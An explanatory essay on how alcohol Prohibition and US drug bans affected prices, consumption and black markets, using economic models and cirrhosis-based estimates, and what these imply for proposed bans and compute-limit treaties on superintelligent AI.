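# Price effects and black markets under alcohol and drug prohibition, and what they imply for a ban on frontier AI

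## What did alcohol and drug prohibition forbid, and what would an AI ban forbid?

A prohibition is a law that forbids people to make or sell a good. The best-known example is the American ban on alcoholic drink from January 1920 to December 1933, known as Prohibition. The United States began to ban drugs such as heroin and cocaine in 1914, and that ban has lasted longer. Economists have studied both to learn how forbidding a good that people still want affects its price, how much of it people use, who sells it and how dangerous it is.

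In 2025 researchers and public figures began calling for a ban on developing the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents can cite the economist Mark Thornton (1991), who called Prohibition a "miserable failure on all counts" and applied the lesson to the war on drugs. Supporters can cite the R Street Institute's *Prohibition worked better than you think*. They can add that training a leading AI model requires a data centre, unlike making gin, which can be done in a kitchen.

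### Alcohol, 1920–1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution established Prohibition. Congress proposed the amendment in December 1917, and the thirty-sixth of the forty-eight states ratified it on 16 January 1919, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Eighteenth Amendment* (2022). It took effect a year later. It forbade the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquors "for beverage purposes", but it did not forbid drinking. The Twenty-First Amendment repealed it on 5 December 1933, when the states completed ratification.

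The amendment did not define "intoxicating". The *Volstead Act*, in force from January 1920, set the threshold at half of one percent alcohol, low enough to cover beer and wine as well as whiskey.

The exemptions were wide. Doctors with a permit could prescribe liquor as medicine, up to a pint of spirits per patient every ten days, and licensed pharmacists could sell it. Clergy could obtain wine for religious rites. Firms with permits could make and buy alcohol for uses other than drinking. Brewers could sell "near beer" with up to half a percent alcohol, and households could make cider and fruit juice that contained alcohol but the law treated as non-intoxicating, as the Minnesota Historical Society's *National Prohibition Act (Volstead Act)* explains. Volstead was trying to moderate the demands of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for the ban, and said he had allowed as much alcohol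 as Congress would accept.

People could also keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and genuine guests, although in a court case the owner had to prove that the liquor was lawful. Officers could not get a warrant to search a private home unless someone was selling liquor there or using part of it for business. The act required a permit to buy liquor, so customers of illegal bars faced some legal risk, but the main penalties fell on makers and sellers. For a first offence, they faced a fine of up to $1,000 or up to six months in prison. Section 18 also outlawed the sale of any device, compound or recipe intended for making illegal liquor.

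Advocates of Prohibition did not expect enforcement to need a large force. The federal government never had more than 2,500 agents enforcing it, according to a University of Texas history unit, and only a few states tried to help. Indiana, for example, banned the sale of cocktail shakers and hip flasks. Federal enforcement money rose from $6.3 million in 1921 to $13.4 million in 1930. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, Thornton's paper for the Cato Institute, gives a lower starting figure of $4.4 million and reports that the Coast Guard spent an average of over $13 million a year on Prohibition as well. These figures exclude state and local spending.

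### Drugs since 1914

The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 put the legal trade in narcotic drugs under federal oversight and made trafficking outside it a crime. Federal control spread over the following decades to marijuana, stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens, and in 1970 Congress replaced nearly all existing drug laws with a single framework. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes this framework as two overlapping systems. The first governs legal supply, requiring manufacturers, pharmacists and doctors to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and follow its rules on records, security and prescriptions. The second imposes criminal penalties on anyone who makes, distributes or possesses a listed drug outside the legal system. The Controlled Substances Act expressly excludes alcohol and tobacco.

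A medical exemption therefore survives from the 1920s on a much larger scale, and the DEA regulates more than two million registrants. The treatment of users changed most. Possessing a controlled drug for personal use is a federal crime that can bring up to a year in prison, whereas the Volstead Act let people keep liquor at home for their own use. Sellers face much heavier penalties than bootleggers did, with ten years to life for distributing large quantities of heroin, cocaine or methamphetamine.

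Drug enforcement is also far better funded than enforcement was under alcohol prohibition. The Department of Justice's *Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)* puts the agency's 2026 budget at $3.25 billion, with about 4,100 special agents. Consumer prices have risen nearly twentyfold since 1930, so that year's $13.4 million would be worth roughly $260 million today. The DEA alone spends about twelve times as much. The White House's *National Drug Control Budget* (2025) requests $9.3 billion for the Justice Department's drug work in 2026 and $7.0 billion for Homeland Security's. Across all departments, $6.9 billion of the request would go to interdiction, which means intercepting drugs, their ingredients and the proceeds in transit.

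Precursors, the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs, matter because these drugs don't require poppy or coca crops. US law controls certain precursors, and the DEA pursues their suppliers at home and abroad. Treaties also commit the United States to control some drugs, whatever Congress might prefer. Yet the ban has become uneven within the country. By February 2024, 24 states had lifted their own prohibitions on recreational marijuana for adults, while federal law still forbade it.

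### Black markets, elasticity and proxies

A *black market* is trade in a good when making, selling or exporting it is illegal. In 1925, a pint of whiskey bought from a pharmacist with a valid prescription was a legal purchase, but the same pint bought from an unlicensed bar was a black-market one. Because the definition includes exporting, a good can be legal to make and own at home and still have a black market abroad.

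The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the amount bought when the price rises by one percent:

elasticity = (% change in quantity bought) ÷ (% change in price)

Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles a week at $10 each, then raises the price to $11 and sells 95. A 10 percent rise in price has cut sales by 5 percent, so the elasticity is −0.5. Economists call demand *inelastic* when this figure is between 0 and −1. Buyers get less drink but spend more, $1,045 instead of $1,000. If sales had dropped to 80 bottles, the elasticity would have been −2 and the shop would have taken in only $880. If a ban raises the price, elasticity determines both how far consumption falls and whether sellers as a group take in more money or less.

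A *proxy* is a recorded figure that researchers use to estimate something nobody recorded. Illegal bars did not report their sales, but doctors still recorded deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause. If cirrhosis deaths in a city fell from 20 to 10 per 100,000 people, a researcher might infer that its residents had been drinking less, but not that they were drinking half as much, because the disease takes years to develop and has other causes.

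### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the ban should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

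The Eighteenth Amendment contained no such conditions, and it forbade a product that millions of people already bought, whereas the signatories want to forbid one that does not yet exist. Their statement does not specify what counts as developing it, who would enforce the ban or in which countries. One signatory, the former British defence secretary Des Browne, argues that Britain should first prohibit development on its own soil and then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which the British defence think tank RUSI published in 2026.

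### A draft agreement with numbers in it

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much more detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition to be led by the United States and China. Nobody can tell in advance what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the computation used in training, which is easier to count.

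Training is the process in which computers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The draft sets these limits:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
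| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the upper limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10²⁴. The draft would therefore forbid much more than *frontier training*, which means training models that match or exceed the most capable so far. The Volstead Act, with its limit of half of one percent alcohol, likewise banned drinks far too weak to make most people drunk.

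A second set of rules covers the chips. Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above that limit, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

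The limit on unregistered clusters reinforces the limits on training, because the largest cluster allowed, sixteen H100s, would need two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. These figures assume that each H100 runs at half its theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, which is realistic but optimistic. At that speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Under the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

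Much would stay legal under the draft treaty. People could go on using existing models, including those whose weights anyone can download, because Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop them. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. But the draft bans some research as well as training, because a better method can substitute for more chips. Neither Prohibition nor drug law forbade research of this kind, although the Volstead Act's ban on recipes for illegal liquor had a somewhat similar purpose.

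The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible tests include a years-long record of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

### What frontier training costs

Frontier training is *capital-intensive*, meaning that it needs large spending on equipment and buildings before it produces anything. It takes thousands of specialised chips working together, in a building with the power and cooling to run them. Scher and colleagues give a mid-2025 price that works out at about $31,000 per H100. At that price, the chips for a site of 100,000 H100s, which they describe as the scale of the very largest AI data centres, would cost about $3.1 billion.

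That sum differs from the cost of a training run because it leaves out the building, electricity, networking equipment and staff, and because the chips can be reused for many runs and other work. But a developer has to buy the chips, or rent them from someone who has, before it can train its first frontier model.

Supporters of a ban rely heavily on this fact. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an entry on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban today need not intrude much on ordinary life, because cutting-edge AI needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. But the entry also concedes that if chips and methods keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years.

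## Why does a ban raise the price of what it forbids?

A ban raises the price of a good mainly by making it more expensive to supply. Illegal sellers lose stock to the police, spend money on hiding and risk prison, and they charge customers more to make up for this. Reuter and Kleiman (1986), in *Risks and Prices*, gave the first systematic account of how this works for drugs. Twenty years later, Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman put the idea into a formula and used it to ask when a ban's benefits outweigh its costs.

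### How sellers charge for risk

Reuter and Kleiman assume that dealers are in business to make money. When police seize a cargo, the dealer has to replace it and adds the cost to the price of the rest. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) compare seizures to a tax. If police seize one-third of all drugs year after year, traffickers will ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and users will pay for the lost half-kilogram too.

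It is harder to put a price on the risk of prison than on a lost cargo. Reuter and Kleiman treat that risk like any other danger at work. Miners and deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers who do similar jobs in safer places, and drug dealers likewise expect extra money for the chance of being arrested, or of being injured or killed by other criminals. *Risk compensation* is the extra money that illegal sellers require for the chance of prison, seizure, robbery or violence.

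Caulkins and Reuter calculate that dealers who would accept a prison term for no less than $500,000, and who each have a 50 percent chance of receiving one, will each demand an extra $250,000. The price then covers their average risk. Half of them collect the money and stay free, while the other half go to prison for half the minimum they would have accepted.

### The price formula

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, assume that many sellers compete and that each unit costs the same to supply however many they sell. Competition then pushes the price down to the cost of supply. Four quantities determine that cost:

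- *c* is the cost of supplying one unit legally, without tax.
- *A* is the seller's spending per unit on avoiding detection, plus the other extra costs of working illegally.
- *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the seller and confiscate the goods.
- *F* is the punishment per unit, expressed in money.

They turn *p* into odds, θ = p/(1 − p), which is the number of units lost for each unit sold. The price is then:

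P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

If a good has c = $10, A = $5, p = 0.2 and F = $25, a seller who prepares five units spends $15 on each, or $75 in total. The authorities seize one of the five and impose a punishment worth $25, raising the total cost to $100. The seller has four units left, so each must sell for $25 to cover that cost. With θ = 0.25, the formula gives the same price, $15 × 1.25 + 0.25 × $25 = $25.

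The ban has therefore added $15 to the price of a $10 good. Of this, $5 pays for hiding and inefficiency, $3.75 for confiscated goods and $6.25 for punishment.

The term *A* covers more than bribes and secret compartments. Illegal sellers cannot use the courts to enforce contracts, and they often choose slower methods of production and transport because these are harder to notice. They may also be less efficient producers to begin with. When Prohibition began, most legal alcohol producers left the business, and people better at evading or bribing the police replaced them. Becker and colleagues reason that if these newcomers had been the cheapest producers, they would already have dominated the legal trade.

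Sellers spend money on hiding until another dollar would save them less than a dollar in expected losses, so a heavier punishment leads them to spend more.

In the example, a seller who escapes makes $10 on each unit, while one who is caught loses the $15 already spent plus a $25 punishment. Four gains of $10 cancel one loss of $40, so the average profit is zero. If the government doubled the punishment to $50, with hiding and the chance of capture unchanged, the price would rise to $31.25 and a seller who escaped would make $16.25. Becker and colleagues use the profits of sellers who escape to explain how successful traffickers can afford to corrupt officials even though the trade as a whole earns no more than its costs.

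### Why elasticity decides how much criminals earn

The price in the example has risen to 2.5 times its legal level. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the amount bought changes by a factor of 2.5 raised to the power of the elasticity. Starting from 100 units, two different elasticities give very different markets:

| | Legal market | Ban, elasticity −0.5 | Ban, elasticity −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
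| Price | $10 | $25 | $25 |
| Units sold | 100 | 63 | 25 |
| Total spending | $1,000 | $1,581 | $632 |

If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, use falls to 63 percent of its old level but spending rises to 158 percent. If it is −1.5, use falls to 25 percent and spending to 63 percent.

Before the ban, legal firms received the $1,000. Afterwards, criminals receive whatever buyers still spend, so the ban creates criminal revenue whether the elasticity is −0.5 ($1,581) or −1.5 ($632). If the government doubles the punishment as before, and the price rises to $31.25, criminal revenue rises to about $1,768 when the elasticity is −0.5 and falls to about $566 when it is −1.5.

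Because sellers' revenue equals their costs in this model, the extra spending pays for more smuggling, concealment and compensation for prison. Becker and colleagues write that when demand is inelastic, enforcement draws resources into the drug business even while it reduces drug use.

Some harms depend on how much people use and others on how much they spend. Caulkins and Reuter list overdose, dependence and crimes committed while intoxicated among the harms that depend on use. Corruption, theft by users who need money and fights between dealers depend more on spending. A price rise can therefore reduce overdoses and increase burglaries. Kleiman (1991), in *Modelling Drug Markets*, cites a saying that drug enforcement creates work for the police who handle burglaries.

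Estimates of the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs are uncertain because data on prices and quantities are scarce. Becker and colleagues report that most estimates are smaller than one in size and centre on about −0.5, but they vary widely, and a few studies found stronger responses. An elasticity of −0.5 is evidence against a cartel controlling the market, because a single seller facing such inelastic demand could earn more by raising the price and would keep raising it until buyers began to respond strongly.

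Demand probably becomes more elastic with time. Habits change slowly, but a high price can discourage people from starting, and some heroin users deliberately go through withdrawal when their habit becomes too expensive. Kleiman infers that steady or steadily rising prices do less damage than fluctuating ones, because users have not had time to adjust to each sudden rise.

### Costs that buyers pay in time and worry

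Kleiman describes a ban as a "wedge" between what a buyer gives up in a purchase and what the seller gets from it. Part of the wedge is the seller's risk, which the formula covers. The rest does not appear in the money price. Buyers have to find a seller who cannot advertise, and they may not be able to judge the quality of what they buy even after using it. They may also fear arrest, and they cannot sue a seller who cheats them. Becker and colleagues add such burdens to the money price to get the full price a buyer faces.

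The difficulty of searching for a seller can strongly affect where people buy. Kleiman reports that for more than a decade heroin of the same purity cost about twice as much in Central Harlem as on the Lower East Side of Manhattan, less than an hour away by subway. Harlem users kept buying near home, even though heroin was the largest item in many of their budgets, because distance, inconvenience and fear of an unfamiliar place outweighed the savings.

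Search time also affects criminal revenue differently than price does. A user who steals can meet a higher price by stealing more, but stolen money doesn't shorten the search for a dealer. When sellers become harder to find but the money price stays the same, people buy less and spend less. Kleiman therefore sees longer searches as a way to reduce use without the side effects of higher prices. Longer searches deter frequent buyers most. An extra 40 minutes of searching is a minor nuisance to someone who buys a month's supply of marijuana, but a serious obstacle to a crack user who buys every day.

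### How a higher import price reaches the street

Drugs pass through several sellers before they reach a user, and governments often target the early stages, such as smuggling. Economists disagree about how much of a price rise at the border sellers pass on to users.

Caulkins and Reuter illustrate the disagreement with heroin that costs $50,000 per kilogram when it enters the country at El Paso and $500,000 per kilogram when dealers sell it in tiny amounts in Chicago. Suppose better border policing raises the import price by half, to $75,000.

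On the *additive* account, each seller passes on the extra $25,000 and little more, so the retail price rises by about 5 percent, to $525,000. On the *multiplicative* account, a percentage rise at one stage produces the same percentage rise at every later stage, so the retail price rises by 50 percent, to $750,000. With an elasticity of −0.5, heroin use would fall by about 2 percent in the additive case and 18 percent in the multiplicative case.

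The additive account describes most legal goods. Jonathan Caulkins, in a chapter of Kleiman's volume, gives the example of a trader who buys digital watches for $2 and sells them for $3. If the purchase price rises to $4, the trader must charge about $5, because competitors would undercut him if he charged $6 to keep the same percentage margin. Much of a drug dealer's cost works the same way, because the risk of arrest and the length of a sentence depend more on how much the dealer handles than on what it is worth.

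Other costs do grow with the value of the drug. Dealers spend more on guarding expensive drugs because they are more worth stealing. Many retail sellers take part of their pay in drugs, so their pay rises with the drug's value. Dealers also cannot go to the police if a courier steals the stock, so they have to pay couriers enough to make keeping the job more attractive than stealing, and more as the stock becomes more valuable.

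Cocaine prices in the 1980s seem to favour the multiplicative account, but they don't show that the wholesale price drove the retail price. Both prices fell to about a third of their 1982 levels by 1989, and Caulkins found that the retail price stayed at roughly 3.5 to 5 times the wholesale price. Both may have fallen because the trade was growing faster than enforcement at every stage, which could have reduced the risk per kilogram for importers and street dealers alike. Caulkins and Reuter still considered the question open in 2010. They suggested that the additive account may fit large wholesale deals, while the multiplicative account may fit the final sales, where the price per gram is very high.

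Reuter and Kleiman doubted that border enforcement would do much to reduce drug use. They argued that smuggling and high-level dealing make up only a modest share of the retail price of cocaine and marijuana, so raising the risks at those stages would barely affect users. That follows if sellers further down the chain add a fixed amount to what they paid, but much less clearly if they add a percentage.

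### Why tougher enforcement may add little

The formula implies that a greater chance of capture or a harsher punishment should raise the price. Yet Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison rose more than fivefold between 1985 and 2005, while the price of cocaine fell by three quarters. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the few available studies and found little evidence that extra enforcement raises prices.

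Part of the explanation may be that *p* depends on enforcement relative to the size of the market. If sales grow tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves. This may describe the early 1980s, when the cocaine market was expanding quickly, but it can't explain the later years, when the market had stopped growing and the number of prisoners kept rising.

Caulkins and Reuter offer other reasons. Dealers misjudge risks and give too little weight to distant punishments, so they may be slow to leave the trade or raise their prices when sentences get longer. Illegal firms also rarely make an accounting loss, so a firm can carry on for years after its earnings stop justifying the danger. In their view, illegality and a modest level of enforcement produce most of the price increase, and further enforcement adds much less. The formula is better at explaining why illegal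 drugs are expensive than at predicting the effect of more arrests.

### A tax instead of a ban

Becker and colleagues argue that a government can often reduce use more by legalizing and taxing a good than by banning it. In the example, the ban raises the price from $10 to $25. The government could instead allow legal sales with a tax of slightly under $15 and keep the same penalties for anyone who sells without paying the tax. Legal sellers would charge just under $25, and illegal sellers could not match that price.

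Use would be nearly the same as under the ban. With an elasticity of −0.5, people would still buy 63 units and spend about $1,581. But the goods would cost only $632 to supply, and the government would collect the remaining $949 or so in tax. Under the ban, all of that money is spent on supplying the good illegally and compensating people for punishment. The government would still have to maintain a credible threat against untaxed sellers, but if the threat worked, there would be few of them to catch, so it would also save on prisons.

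A government could reduce use further by raising both the tax and the penalties for evading it. Becker and colleagues find that when demand is inelastic, the best tax leads to a higher price than the best-run ban, and so to less consumption.

The proof by Becker and colleagues assumes that the government can set whatever penalties it needs to keep untaxed sellers out. In practice, the government may have trouble telling untaxed goods from taxed ones. Becker and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that a ban can be easier to enforce than a tax, because possession of the goods is itself evidence of a crime. Becker and colleagues also concede that some offenders cannot pay large fines, which leaves prison as the alternative.

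The proof also assumes that illegality itself does not greatly reduce demand, and Becker and colleagues say the evidence on this is unclear. This assumption is a weak point because legal shops would spare buyers the search, the doubtful quality and the fear of arrest, so more people might buy at any given price. The tax would then have to be higher than in the example to match the effect of the ban.

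### When a ban costs more than it saves

The same reasoning shows when a ban does more harm than good, even without considering a tax. In the earlier example of a legal market, 100 units sell at $10 and the elasticity is −0.5. If a small amount of enforcement raises the price by 1 percent, to $10.10, sales fall to about 99.5 units, but total spending rises by about $5. Sellers now use up $5 more in resources to supply half a unit less.

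Users have also lost half a unit that was worth about $5 to them. The total loss is $10, so enforcement is worthwhile only if that half-unit would have done more than $10 of harm to other people. This is equivalent to harm of more than $20 per unit, or twice the price.

Becker and colleagues' general condition is that enforcement is worthwhile only if the *social value* of another unit is below P(1 + 1/ε), where P is the price and ε is the elasticity of demand. Social value is the unit's value to the user minus the harm to everyone else. Equivalently, the harm to others must exceed the price divided by the size of the elasticity. This threshold is twice the price at an elasticity of −0.5 and two-thirds of the price at −1.5. It leaves out the cost of police, courts and prisons, which is also greater when demand is inelastic, because the trade to be policed shrinks more slowly.

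If demand is inelastic and an additional unit has any net benefit to society, the best policy in this model is not to intervene in the market. Becker and colleagues conclude that, at a long-run elasticity of about −0.5, the American drug war could be justified only if drugs' harm to others were more than twice their benefit to users.

People can agree on every price and quantity in the market and still disagree about the ban, because they differ on what counts as a benefit. Becker and colleagues measure benefit by what users are willing to pay, and do not try to derive the social value. Kleiman points to strong evidence that many drug purchases are not rational choices, since some users lose control over their habits and seek help to stop. Someone who gives such purchases no value would need to find only $10 of harm per unit in the example, instead of $20, to support the ban.

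### If one use could do very large harm

Now suppose each use of a good is worth $1 million to the user and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 billion of damage to others. The expected harm is $10 million per use. With a price of $1 million and an elasticity of −0.5, the threshold is $2 million, so enforcement easily passes the test. It would also pass at an elasticity of −1.5, where the threshold is about $667,000.

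Whether a ban is justified then depends much less on elasticity than on the estimate of harm. Changing the elasticity from −0.5 to −1.5 changes the threshold by a factor of three, while lowering the chance of disaster from one in ten to one in a million cuts the expected harm by a factor of 100,000. People who want to prohibit superintelligence because they fear human extinction disagree with their opponents mainly about how likely disaster is.

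The case for a tax also weakens. In Becker and colleagues' model, the best legal output is zero when another unit does more harm than good and enforcement costs nothing. A tax high enough to stop every sale has the same effect as a ban, and a lower one lets anyone with enough money go ahead. Fines and lawsuits afterwards are no substitute, because hardly anyone could pay for damage on that scale.

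Partial success is also worth less for an AI ban than for a drug ban. If a ban cuts heroin use to 63 percent of its former level, it prevents roughly 37 percent of the harm. But suppose 100 AI projects each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is about 63 percent. Cutting the number of projects to 63 lowers that chance only to 47 percent, and getting it below 10 percent would require cutting the number to ten or fewer.

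## Did Prohibition make Americans drink less?

Americans drank much less at the start of Prohibition than they had ten years earlier. By the end they were drinking more again, though probably still less than before the ban. Economists broadly accept this, but they disagree about how large the fall was and how much of it the ban caused. Some signs of heavy drinking were already declining before the ban began in January 1920, and drinking did not rebound sharply upon repeal in December 1933.

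### Why nobody knows the true figure

Federal tax records show roughly how much alcohol people bought before 1920. Prohibition ended most legal sales, and therefore most of the records. Revenue from taxes on spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929, according to Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 essay by the historian Jack Blocker.

Researchers therefore rely on proxies, mainly deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, mental hospital admissions for psychosis caused by drink, and arrests for drunkenness. They measure how each proxy moved with recorded sales when alcohol was legal, then estimate drinking during the ban by assuming that the same relationship held. If a 10 percent fall in drinking normally went with a 5 percent fall in cirrhosis deaths, a 15 percent fall in those deaths during Prohibition would suggest that drinking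 had dropped by nearly 30 percent.

Cirrhosis is the most widely used proxy for drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, checked it against recorded drinking in sixteen countries from the 1950s to the 1990s. Countries that drank more tended to have more cirrhosis deaths, with a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. The link was weaker within single countries, and in several, cirrhosis rose or fell a lot while drinking barely changed.

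Cirrhosis deaths are also hard to match to drinking in a particular year. A damaged liver can partly recover when a drinker stops, so deaths may fall soon after drinking does, but they may take years to rise again when drinking resumes. Cirrhosis mostly kills people aged 55 to 75 who have drunk heavily for a long time, so the death rate is a poor measure of drinking among moderate drinkers or the young. Arrests respond to changes in drinking much faster, but they also depend on what the police choose to do.

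### A steep fall and a partial recovery

In *The Consumption of Alcoholic Beverages under Prohibition*, published in 1932 while the ban was still in force, the economist Clark Warburton estimated drinking from the sources of illegal production, from death rates and from drunkenness arrests, and compared the results. Thornton's Cato Institute paper reports Warburton's finding that the quantity of alcohol Americans bought may have fallen by 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30. In Warburton's series, consumption per person was lowest in the depression year of 1921 and began to rise in 1922.

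Nearly sixty years later, Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate drinking in the missing years. They found that it fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose sharply over the next several years to between 60 and 70 percent. Warburton's figure implies about 80 percent for the later period.

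Thornton attributes the recovery in drinking to new illegal producers, who improved their methods and expanded even though the government was spending more on enforcement. He thinks drinking would probably have passed its pre-Prohibition level if the ban had continued. Miron and Zwiebel's estimates give that forecast little support. They found that Americans drank almost the same amount just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and that consumption took about another decade to return to roughly its pre-Prohibition level, even with legal shops and bars.

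### What the price rise implies

Miron and Zwiebel combined their estimate with evidence that alcohol prices had roughly tripled. With a constant elasticity, consumption of 65 percent, the middle of their range, gives:

elasticity = ln(0.65) ÷ ln(3) = −0.43 ÷ 1.10 ≈ −0.4

This is close to the −0.5 that Becker and colleagues reported as typical for illegal drugs. Miron and Zwiebel inferred that respect for the law and social pressure had done little to reduce drinking. If many people had given up alcohol because it was illegal or shameful, consumption should have fallen further than the price alone could explain.

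But the calculation uses prices in the money of the day. Warburton compared prices in 1911–15 with those in 1926–30, and Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition, compared 1916 with 1928. Dills and Miron point out that the general price level rose by about 75 percent between the two periods. A tripled price was therefore only about 1.7 times as high relative to other goods, which makes the implied elasticity much larger:

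| Consumption under the ban, compared with before | Elasticity if alcohol became 3 times as expensive | Elasticity if it became 1.7 times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (Miron and Zwiebel) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 80% (Warburton) | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The correction also weakens the inference about law and social pressure. With an elasticity of −0.5, a price 1.7 times as high would reduce drinking to about 76 percent of its old level. If drinking actually fell to 65 percent, something besides price was also keeping people from drinking. With an elasticity of −0.8, the price increase would explain the whole fall to 65 percent. We can't tell from studies of legal alcohol which elasticity is right, since their estimates range from almost zero for some groups to well beyond −1.

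No one knows the average price drinkers paid, either. Fisher's price quotations, as given in the Cato Institute paper, show beer rising by more than 700 percent, brandies by 433 percent and spirits by 270 percent. Adjusted for general inflation, beer cost more than four and a half times as much as before and spirits about twice as much. The average therefore depends on what people bought, and drinkers were moving from beer to spirits.

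The prices Warburton collected also varied widely, and the lowest quotes for some drinks were below pre-ban prices, even without adjusting for inflation. Buyers had good reason to look for those bargains and stock up. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) suggests that prices may not have risen much at all, because bootleggers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. A ban removes the tax that legal sellers used to pay, which offsets part of the extra cost of working illegally.

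Miron had by then become more doubtful that the ban had reduced drinking. He concluded that it had a modest effect and had "possibly even" increased drinking. Among several possible explanations, he suggested a *forbidden fruit* effect, in which banning alcohol made people want it more and so offset part of the effect of higher prices. The data on total drinking cannot distinguish this effect from inelastic demand or a small price rise.

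### States that went dry early

National figures can show that drinking fell after 1920, but many other things changed in those years. One way to isolate the law's effect is to compare places. Thirty-two states had adopted their own prohibition laws before the national ban took effect, most of them after 1906, so Dills and Miron checked whether cirrhosis deaths fell more in states that went dry than in those that did not.

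They used an equation of this form for each state and year:

cirrhosis rate = state effect + year effect + γ × state ban + ρ × last year's cirrhosis rate + error

The *state effect* accounts for lasting differences between states, such as consistently heavier drinking in some of them. The *year effect* accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a war. *State ban* equals 1 if the state had a prohibition law in force and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the effect of that law. Cirrhosis develops slowly, so a state with many deaths from it one year tends to have many the next, and the term with ρ accounts for this.

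State bans made very little difference. Dills and Miron, using data from 1900 to 1997, estimated that these bans reduced cirrhosis deaths by less than 1 percent between 1910 and 1933. When the data ended in 1919 or 1950, the bans appeared to raise the death rate slightly. Some of the largest falls in the death rate before 1920 occurred in New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, which had no state ban.

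This is weak evidence about a national ban, because the state laws left so much alcohol available. Alabama let each citizen bring in two quarts of spirits every fifteen days, and Virginia allowed a quart every thirty. Mail-order liquor sold briskly in many dry communities. The dry states were also mostly rural, and 52 percent of Americans still lived in wet states in 1918.

### The national ban and cirrhosis

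The national ban began in every state at once, so no state could serve as a comparison. The year effects in the equation would absorb the effect of Prohibition along with every other nationwide change. To estimate Prohibition's effect, Dills and Miron replaced the year effects with measures of national Prohibition and other national influences, including income, the tax on spirits, the restrictions of 1917–19, and the age and sex of the population. They also included the British cirrhosis rate as a rough guide to attitudes to drink, because the temperance movement was active in Britain too.

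Dills and Miron concluded that constitutional Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent. Earlier writers had put the fall at almost 50 percent by comparing a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925. The estimates differ mostly because deaths fell before 1920, and the earlier writers attributed all of that decline to Prohibition. Dills and Miron counted only how far deaths stayed below the level expected from the low starting point and the other influences.

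Their result is less precise than the range suggests. They ran twenty versions of the calculation, with different years, taxes and measures of Prohibition, and the estimates ranged from a 31 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase, with an average reduction of 12.6 percent. All ten versions that used data up to 1997 showed a reduction, of between 8 and 31 percent, so the increases came only from the shorter period ending in 1950.

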